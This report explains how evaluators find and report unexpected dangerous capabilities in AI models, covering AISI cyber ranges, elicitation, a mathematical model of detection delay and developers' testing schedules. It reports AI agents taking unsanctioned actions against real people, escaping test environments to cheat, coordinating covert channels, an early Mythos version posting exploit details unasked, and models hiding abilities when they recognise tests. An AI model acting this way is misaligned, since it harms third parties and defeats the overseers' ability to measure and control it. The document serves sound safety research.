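# How evaluators detect and report unexpected dangerous capabilities in AI models

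## Unexpected dangerous capabilities and the people who look for them

AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and some of these tests reveal abilities nobody had planned for. In a recent example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 1 December 2026). AISI had planted no attack route and ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

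A dangerous capability is something a model can do, such as hacking autonomously or helping with biological weapons, that could cause or enable large-scale harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of such harm. The paper includes an early list of nine dangerous capabilities. Some are offensive skills, such as cyberattack, persuasion and acquiring weapons. Others would help a model evade human oversight, such as the ability to tell a test from real use.

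*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts a skill as a dangerous capability only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. That depends on who is using the model and what they still lack. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage practical work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the effect of newer ones.

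One way a dangerous capability can be unexpected is by exceeding the forecast trend, as the Zero Energy result did. The Romanian news article *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (CursDeGuvernare) reported that AISI kept raising its cyber forecasts during 2026 and that the models still exceeded them.

A model may also cross a threshold earlier than planned. A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a law requires action. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, includes models that can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which it was still testing and had not yet released. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High.

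A capability may also be missing from the list of things tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model, trained partly on genomic data, that identifies biological threats humans have missed. Nobody would have written a test for those threats. Something similar happened, to a lesser extent, on AISI's Zero Energy range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which they had not done on any earlier AISI range.

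### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's capability from its propensity, meaning its tendency to use an ability to cause harm. A model can have either without the other. CSIS points out that one model may obediently help a criminal, while another may break rules in an attempt to be helpful without posing great danger.

A single event in a test can still reveal both, as examples from the summer of 2026 show. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute had given AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

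To act this way, an agent needs both the ability to take the steps and the inclination to take them without being told to. Evaluators choose permissive conditions so that they can see what an agent is able to do, but those conditions also leave it room to go beyond its task. A score for solving the challenge would have recorded only the agents' ability, but network traffic showed that they had gone beyond the task.

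AISI researchers later studied the tendency separately, in simulated copies of the original test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often produced reasoning that its targets were simulated, on grounds the researchers judged invalid. They advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when it comes with such reasoning. The July attack on the AI company Hugging Face also involved both a capability and a tendency. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to leave their test environment, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

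### Who tests, when and with what access

Developers' own teams are the first to look for dangerous capabilities. They know how the model was made and can work with it more deeply than an outsider can through a software interface, so Shevlane and colleagues see no substitute for internal testing. But these teams are judging their employer's product. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside reviewers have no such obvious conflict of interest.

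Government institutes form a second group. AISI receives models through voluntary agreements with the major companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Institutes sometimes work together, as when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Independent organisations, such as the security company Irregular, also evaluate models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real systems. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

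Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers look for warning signs in smaller or earlier models before training a new one, then test the new model at regular intervals during training, before release, and after release. Tests after release matter because users find new ways to prompt a model and developers keep updating it. A model used only by the developer's staff may also need testing before they start using it, since it could, for example, insert subtle vulnerabilities into the company's code.

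Outside evaluators usually get access to a model late and for a short time. Charnock and colleagues found that pre-release access ranged from none to more than 20 business days, and that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI tested a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The median Zero Energy run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and the older GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. Four days is enough time for two 42.6-hour runs in sequence. Evaluators can run many in parallel, but they have little time to notice a fault in the set-up, fix it and start again.

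Access also varies in depth. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens the whole system, including its internal activations, and allows evaluators to train the model further.

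Knowing the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own results helps evaluators with access to a model look for what the developer missed. Even black-box access can reveal a lot if the developer supplies a version that does not refuse requests. Without special access, evaluators have to test the public product, whose guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do.

### Elicitation and the lower bound

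Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It includes better prompts, software tools, extra attempts and fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case that shows how much it matters. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes data past the space reserved for it. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

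The same model produced both results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, makes the general point that if testers don't report how they elicited a capability, their claim describes the test configuration rather than the model.

A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model fails a task, either it lacks the ability or the evaluators have not found how to bring it out, and Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell which. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, which is evidence about that model in that set-up but does not prove that it could never succeed. AISI called its findings on the two models that passed "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. Better scaffolding or a larger budget might improve those results.

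An ability is harder to detect when the model hides it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues mathematically that if a model can make every distinction its evaluator makes, it can behave exactly like a model without the ability. Trying harder to elicit the ability does not help, though an evaluator who can make finer distinctions might. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model cooperated.

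The problem is more manageable in principle for misuse by people, because evaluators need only be better than likely attackers at drawing out a capability, and they may have tools that attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning but doubt that current tests meet the condition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, gives their doubt some support. One policy it examined listed prompting, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to draw out capabilities, but gave no evidence that these matched what an attacker would try.

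The result is a lower bound on the models' skill at the task tested, and well-defended companies may be harder to break into. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Help Net Security reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

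### From a test to a response

A finding has to pass through five steps before it can reduce any danger, and it can be lost at each of them.

1. Tested. Someone has to run a relevant test while the capability exists. Capabilities that are missing from the test list drop out here, as do those that appear between two tests. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the gap between early signs and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the testing interval, a delay that a mathematical model can estimate.
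2. Elicited. The model has to show the ability. Poor tools, too few attempts, active safeguards or deliberate underperformance can all keep it out of sight.
3. Recognised. Someone has to see what happened and grasp its importance. A pass mark may conceal how the model passed. After its July incident AISI introduced real-time monitoring of test runs, as it explains in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).
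4. Reported. The news has to reach people who could act. A contract may forbid an outside evaluator to speak, a developer may fear its competitors, and publication may itself give attackers ideas.
5. Acted on. The recipient needs the authority and the means to respond, and the finder of a capability, the coordinator who sorts reports and the defender who acts on them may be three separate bodies. A response can also be too narrow. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI discovered agents coordinating exploits weeks before the Hugging Face attack, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their channel.

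Epidemiologists use the term under-ascertainment for cases of a disease that exist but never enter the records. Applied to AI, it means the gap between the dangerous capabilities or incidents that exist and those that people find and record. Losses at the first three steps account for the capabilities and incidents that nobody notices. The gap is wider for a government or a rival developer that depends on reports, because it also misses what is lost at the fourth step.

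These losses multiply. If, for illustration, 80% of dangerous capabilities got through each of the first four steps, only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would reach anyone outside the organisation that found them. Nobody knows the real percentages, so a short list of reports could mean that dangerous capabilities are rare or that most of them go unseen. There are also two kinds of delay. Detection delay is the time from when a capability first exists, or an event happens, until someone notices it. Reporting delay is the time from then until those who could act, or the public, hear of it.

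### Three kinds of communication

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often group together as "reporting". The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper describes information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, which depends on trust and usually happens before any harm. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and a law or an order normally requires it. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, which the affected developer usually leads, often under severe time pressure.

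The distinction determines whether an unexpected test result must be reported or can be shared voluntarily. The Forum wants voluntary sharing to handle most near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and early warning signs, because very broad reporting duties could overwhelm authorities with minor cases and discourage candour. That reasoning is sensible, although the Forum represents companies that would bear the duties. Sharing a laboratory result like Zero Energy, which involved no victim and no breach, would probably be voluntary, however alarming the result was. The Forum's sharing agreement does cover "capabilities of concern", its term for those that could cause large-scale harm to society.

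Shevlane and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2023, which they called "incident reporting." It included sharing worrying test results with other developers, much of which the Forum would now class as information sharing. They suggested that developers promptly tell one another about unexpected or important alignment problems, and also report when a model passes certain dangerous-capability thresholds. To limit what competitors could learn from a warning, developers could set those thresholds high and withhold further details until release.

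## A mathematical model of how late testing finds a danger

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han of Teesside University built a mathematical model of dangerous-capability testing to study detection delay. They wanted to help policymakers see how much warning a set of tests can give. Their results come from formulas and computer simulations with numbers chosen for illustration. They did not measure how well any real test works.

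### From test results to an estimate of danger

The mathematical model puts all dangers on a single scale, y, which runs from 0 to 10 in the paper's examples. Evaluators cannot directly see an AI model's true level of danger at time t, written y_t, but they have tests for different levels. A test for a level above y_t always comes back negative, because the AI model lacks the ability. A test for a level below y_t may detect the ability or miss it.

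The evaluators' estimate, written ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. The paper assumes no false alarms, so ŷ can never exceed y_t.

Test sensitivity, written r(y), is how well the tests detect the danger at level y, expressed as a rate per unit of the scale. In a thin slice of width du around level u, the tests detect the danger with a probability of about r(u) × du. For example, if r is 0.5, the tests covering a slice 0.1 units wide have about a 5% chance of detecting the danger.

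The estimate ends up at or below a given level only if the tests miss in every slice between that level and y_t. Multiplying the chances of a miss, and making the slices ever thinner, gives the paper's main formula:

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from ŷ to y_t

F(ŷ) is the probability that the estimate is no higher than ŷ. Bova and colleagues derive the formula slightly differently. The estimate is y only if the tests detect danger at y and at no higher level, so the probability density at y is r(y) × F(y). The density is also the slope of F, so the slope of ln F is r. Integrating down from y_t, where F equals 1, gives the formula. Statisticians call r a reversed hazard rate, a term from survival analysis, which usually studies how long machines take to fail or patients take to die.

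The formula also gives the chance that the tests find nothing. If the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout and the AI model is at level 5, that chance is exp(−2.5), or about 8%.

### Detecting that an AI model has crossed a threshold

Let y* be a threshold on this scale. The tests reveal that an AI model has crossed it if the estimate is at least y*, which happens with probability

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y_t

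If sensitivity is constant, the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−r × (y_t − y*)). When an AI model is 2 units past the threshold and the sensitivity is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the chance of detection is 63%. If the sensitivity is 0.25, the chance drops to 39%.

At the moment an AI model crosses the threshold, the chance of detection is zero however good the tests are, because only tests above the threshold can reveal the crossing and the model cannot yet pass them. The chance rises as the model becomes more dangerous. If r is 0.5, it reaches 95% about 6 units past the threshold. If r is 0.25, it reaches 95% about 12 units past the threshold, a distance greater than the paper's entire scale.

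The same formula shows how far below the real threshold evaluators need to set a warning level. If they set it b units below, the chance that they get the warning by the time the AI model reaches the real threshold is 1 − exp(−r × b). A 95% chance again requires a margin of 6 units at a sensitivity of 0.5 and 12 units at 0.25. Halving the sensitivity doubles the margin needed, so developers cannot choose a sensible safety margin without some idea of how sensitive their tests are.

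### Bias and lag

The paper's summary and section 3.2 define bias as E[ŷ | y_t] − y_t, the expected estimate minus the true level. This is zero or negative because the estimate can never exceed the true level. But section 3.2 also says that the bias "will be positive", and a footnote says that false alarms could make it negative. Both statements fit the opposite formula, y_t − E[ŷ], which measures how far the estimate falls short, so calling it the "shortfall" avoids the confusion. The slip does not affect the results, since the paper's graphs show the distance between the estimate and the true level.

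When sensitivity is constant, the shortfall starts small because an estimate cannot go below zero, then levels off at 1/r. Tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 therefore underestimate the danger by about 2 units on average, and those with a sensitivity of 0.25 by about 4.

Lag is the time between crossing a threshold and detecting the crossing. In the paper's first example, the threshold is at level 5, danger grows by 1 unit per time step, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. The reported results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. The better tests have an expected lag of 0.5 time steps and the weaker ones 1.5. The weaker tests also have a just under 10% chance of never detecting the crossing. That is fairly good for weak tests, and Bova and colleagues attribute it to the tests' even coverage of the whole scale.

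They then cut the sensitivity of both sets to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The better set now misses about 10% of crossings and the weaker set about 40%. Yet the weaker set's expected lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27, because the average includes only crossings that the tests eventually detect. When tests for high levels are poor, many crossings that would have been detected late are never detected, and so drop out of the average. An evaluator who reported only the delays of successful detections could seem to be getting faster while missing more crossings.

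If the threshold lies above level 6, where the tests are weak, both sets miss more than 80% of crossings. Evaluators could instead swap the two sensitivities and test well only above level 6. If those tests were sensitive enough, evaluators would have a good chance of eventually detecting the crossing, but about one time step later. They would also have badly underestimated the danger all the way up to the threshold.

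The length of a time step depends on how quickly AI models become more dangerous. If danger grows twice as fast, the lag lasts half as many months, but the AI model is just as far past the threshold when testing finds the danger. That growth is hard to predict, as AISI found when models kept exceeding its cyber forecasts in 2026.

### Competition, uncertainty and limited budgets

Bova and colleagues also simulated evaluators building their tests over time. In the simulation of competition, developers invest heavily in new tests at first, then quickly cut back. The early money pays for tests somewhat ahead of current AI models, so the shortfall initially shrinks. Eventually the models become too capable for those tests. A large shortfall then appears just past the threshold, and the chance of detecting that a model has crossed it is very low. Bova and colleagues warn that the good early results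 could lead people to think they understand the dangers well.

The simulation assumes that competition makes developers spend less on testing, so it is not evidence that this happens. The researchers base the assumption on earlier models of technology races, in which companies sacrifice safety to be first, and on the limited time that leading developers give outside evaluators. The simulation's contribution is to show that the damage from a spending cut appears only after the older tests stop being useful.

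Competition can also produce fewer and larger jumps in capability between releases. Evaluators then have fewer chances to learn how danger grows, and an AI model can move from below the threshold to well above it between two tests.

Uncertainty about progress makes it hard to decide where to put the tests. If evaluators knew how dangerous the next AI model would be, it would be best to put all their effort at that level and just below it. But they have to extrapolate from past estimates, which are already too low. They may then aim the next tests too low as well, and the errors accumulate. Sudden acceleration is especially hard to catch, because evaluators who rely on the past trend expect dangerous models later than they arrive.

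The paper considers two simple ways to spend a limited budget. One is to test only near the estimated frontier, but evaluators who do this fall further and further behind. The other is to test only for a distant threshold, which leaves evaluators unable to see AI models approaching it. They may take the lack of detections as reassurance and cut their testing, or they may detect the crossing too late to prepare a response. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing each period's budget between tests near the frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They add that evaluators who start late have less time to build the tests and less information about where to aim them.

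The paper gives no figures for the size of these effects or for the best division of the budget. Its advice is plausible, but it is more a structured argument than an experimental result. One of its more practical suggestions is that evaluators register new tests in advance, stating which results they would expect if their current estimates were right and which if those estimates were too low.

### How many runs, and how often

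Bova and colleagues do not calculate how many runs a test needs or how many months should pass between rounds of testing. The following calculations are elementary probability and do not come from their paper.

Suppose that an AI model has a dangerous ability and shows it in a fraction q of runs. If evaluators do n independent runs, they see the ability at least once with probability

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n

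If q, the chance that a single run shows the behaviour, is 5%, 10 runs give a 40% chance of seeing it at least once and 60 runs give 95%. If q is 1%, 60 runs give only 45%, and reaching 95% takes 299 runs. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test occurred in about 8% of runs. At that rate, a test with 10 runs would have missed them 43% of the time.

A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear. If an ability works in 2% of runs, evaluators would miss it in 60 runs about 30% of the time. An attacker who could make 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. More runs would make a miss less likely, but they can be expensive on long tasks such as Zero Energy.

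Now suppose that evaluators test every T months and that the ability appears at a random moment between two rounds. They wait T/2 months on average for the next round. If each round detects the ability with probability p, they also go through an average of 1/p − 1 failed rounds, each of which costs another T months. The mean delay is therefore

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With a round of testing every 6 months and a 50% chance of detection in each round, the mean delay is 9 months. Three rounds in a row would miss one in eight dangerous abilities, leaving them hidden for more than a year. Testing every 3 months with the same chance of detection would reduce the mean delay to 4.5 months. Perfect tests every 6 months would reduce it to 3 months, but no test can bring the mean below half the interval between rounds.

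With a fixed number of runs a year, larger rounds have to be less frequent. The table compares three ways of dividing 120 runs a year when q is 5%.

| Schedule | Chance of detection per round | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 runs every 6 months | 95% | 3.3 months |
| 30 runs every 3 months | 79% | 2.3 months |
| 10 runs every month | 40% | 2.0 months |

In this calculation, more frequent rounds find the danger sooner, although going from quarterly to monthly testing gains little. The calculation assumes that the ability persists once it appears, that q stays the same, that runs and rounds are independent, and that evaluators recognise a success at once. It also leaves out the work of preparing a round, which mattered a great deal at Anthropic.

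### Testing schedules in developers' safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for evaluating and reducing severe risks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that had published one. The earliest frameworks specified when tests had to take place.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of a later version, recounts that Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Google DeepMind's first framework also required tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. According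 to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, the tests were supposed to include a safety buffer of at least six times the effective compute, so that an AI model could not reach a critical level between two rounds of testing.

A compute trigger makes testing more frequent when training speeds up, which limits how far an AI model can advance between rounds. A calendar trigger catches improvements that need little new training, such as better tools.

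In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold compute trigger but extended the three months to six. According to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. A review of the policy's first year gives this some support. Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer mentioned in the policy, and the company said its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

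Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. But in a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, though the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. That may well have been true in 2024, but the argument is much weaker once models come close to a threshold.

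In the formula for delay, testing every 3 months instead of every 6 reduces the mean delay in the table from 3.3 to 2.3 months. But this advantage disappears if rushed preparation lowers the per-run rate from 5% to about 3.2%. Poor elicitation can easily cause a loss of that size, so Anthropic's reasoning for a longer interval is sound in principle. Whether the longer interval was the right choice depends on how much better the six-monthly tests became, and the company gave no figures for that.

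Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for the models the report covers. It must also publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

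These deadlines are for publishing, so they limit detection delay only indirectly. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, however long the model has had the capability. A Risk Report may also describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, so the latest report could be about seven months out of date just before the next one is due, unless Anthropic has published a separate analysis in the meantime.

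Google has also switched from testing at fixed intervals to testing when particular events occur. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, except possibly for low-risk deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers. After each later round of post-training, the company checks whether the model's capabilities have increased materially. If the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, it repeats the full assessment before releasing the updated version. The framework's section on these assessments gives no interval in months or compute.

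Google still keeps the idea of a safety buffer by setting "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds. This is a sensible response to uncertain progress, but outsiders cannot tell what rate of progress would trigger it, and "may" leaves the decision to the company.

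Under event-based rules, T in the formula is the time between releases or major updates, which can be shorter than three months for a company that releases models often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, reports tests for biological, chemical, cyber and AI research capabilities before that model's release in September. These rules work less well for a model that stays inside the company for a long time, because there is no release date by which it must be tested. Both companies have provisions for internal models, but these rely more on the company's own judgment that something has changed.

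No testing schedule helps detect a danger that nobody tests for, because sensitivity to it is zero. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies it assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

### Where the assumptions fail

The most obvious simplification in the Bova model is that it measures danger on a single scale. The researchers defend this by arguing that more severe capabilities are probably harder for AI systems to achieve. That may be reasonable within one field, such as hacking, but there is no natural way to rank a hacking skill against a biology skill. Ranking is even harder when capabilities combine, because moderate abilities in planning, deception and cyberattack may be more dangerous together than a high level of any one of them. Bova and colleagues name the combination of capabilities as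 a question for future work.

The assumption that there are no false alarms matters because the estimate is the highest level any test detects, so a single mistaken detection at a high level would raise it. In the paper's simulations the estimate never goes down, so the mistake would be permanent. Real evaluators would investigate a surprising result before accepting it. This adds to the delay, and the paper warns that people under a tight deadline may dismiss real warnings as false alarms.

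Nobody knows the true sensitivity of real tests either. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by two independent organisations, Apollo Research and METR, to see whether they could estimate it. Apollo reported how often AI models pursued misaligned goals through deception, and METR reported pass rates on groups of software and research tasks. Neither result measures how often the tests would miss an ability that a model has. To measure that, evaluators would need models whose abilities they already knew, or an indirect method, such as the one epidemiologists use to estimate unseen cases from two overlapping lists. The researchers left a full case study to future work and wrote that their assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice.

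Small changes in a test can also alter its sensitivity. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answer options are arranged. Tests with a single prompt can miss problems that emerge over a longer conversation. After incidents in its own tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. The pause protects outsiders, but it makes abilities that a model shows only on the open internet harder to find.

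The calculation depends heavily on runs and rounds being independent. Runs in one test usually share the same prompt, tools and software, so one fault can invalidate them all. If there is a 50% chance that the set-up prevents an AI model from showing an ability, no number of runs can raise the chance of detection above 50%. If evaluators reuse the same faulty set-up in the next round, that round adds nothing. The Bova model is more pessimistic than the delay formula because it assumes that an unchanged test keeps giving the same result. New information then comes only from new tests or from an AI model that has advanced far enough to pass further tests. This is a reason for evaluators to spend part of the budget on changing the tools, the prompts or the people who run the tests, even if that means fewer runs.

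The most troubling failure of independence occurs when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Suppose it hides an ability at random in half of all runs. The per-run rate then falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of detecting the ability in 60 runs falls from 95% to 78%. Doubling the number of runs would bring the chance back to about 95%. But more runs do not help if the model recognises a feature that every run shares, because it can then hide the ability in all of them.

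Developers now acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger covert capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. AISI's study of Mythos 5 shows that a model can also form poorly founded beliefs about whether it is being tested. None of this establishes how often models hide dangerous abilities, and evaluators have no reliable figure to put into a formula.

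Bova and colleagues expect the effect to change as models improve. A model that is just learning to deceive may do so only under favorable conditions, so evaluators have to search widely. The skill becomes easier to find as it becomes more general. A still more capable model may then deceive the evaluators during testing, which would lower sensitivity again. Evaluators would then see fewer signs of danger in successive models and could conclude that the models were becoming safer.

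## Cyber capabilities found in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic easily brought out the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in each of ten trials. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer learn much about its best models from Cybench. It was harder to judge how large the advance was and to decide whom to tell first.

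### How the capability came to light

The first signs appeared during training and concerned Claude Mythos Preview's general ability. According to the model's system card, a document about its tests and risks, these signs worried Anthropic enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first such review, before staff could use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February. In testing, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

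The review missed some of the risks. In a later behavioural test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a closed-off computer and message the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions, and admitted that it had not known how much risk those versions posed when it first deployed them. Its automated tests had been poor imitations of the long sessions on networked computers in which such behaviour occurs.

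The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders. Its statement to the press was much milder, mentioning "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" and saying the company was being deliberate about the release.

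Some outsiders already knew more. Early-access customers were trying the model by then, and many partners had used it for several weeks before the April announcement, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also said it had briefed senior US officials on the model's full capabilities before any external release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Officials had at least 12 days' notice before the announcement if "external release" includes the customer trials, but may have had less if it means only the April launch. In Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), a company official said the briefings included the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of US civilian networks.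 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark confirmed on the record that the company had informed the Trump administration about the model, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

### Restricted access

Anthropic gave access to the model only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly on the lessons within 90 days. It monitored the partners for signs of misuse but did not block requests automatically, so that defenders could work freely.

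Anthropic also noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The company's most visible response to a dangerous capability was therefore voluntary, and a less cautious developer could have sold the same model without breaking an equivalent policy.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the restricted model on the day of the announcement. They used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

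CISA, an important defender, still had no access two weeks after the launch, two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A briefing can help such an agency plan, but it does not let the agency search government software for the flaws an attacker with a similar model would find. By July, CISA was using Mythos to audit government code and had found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to sources in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

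The partners' head start ended on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards against hacking requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had recently considered all existing safeguards insufficient. In October, Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for three tiers of access to its strongest cyber capabilities.

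### The 32-step attack

AISI tested the model independently. Its main test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The test is harder than a set of separate hacking puzzles because the model has to apply what it learns on one machine to the next, and an early failure can stop the whole attack.

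AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the evaluation did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

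The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer systems.

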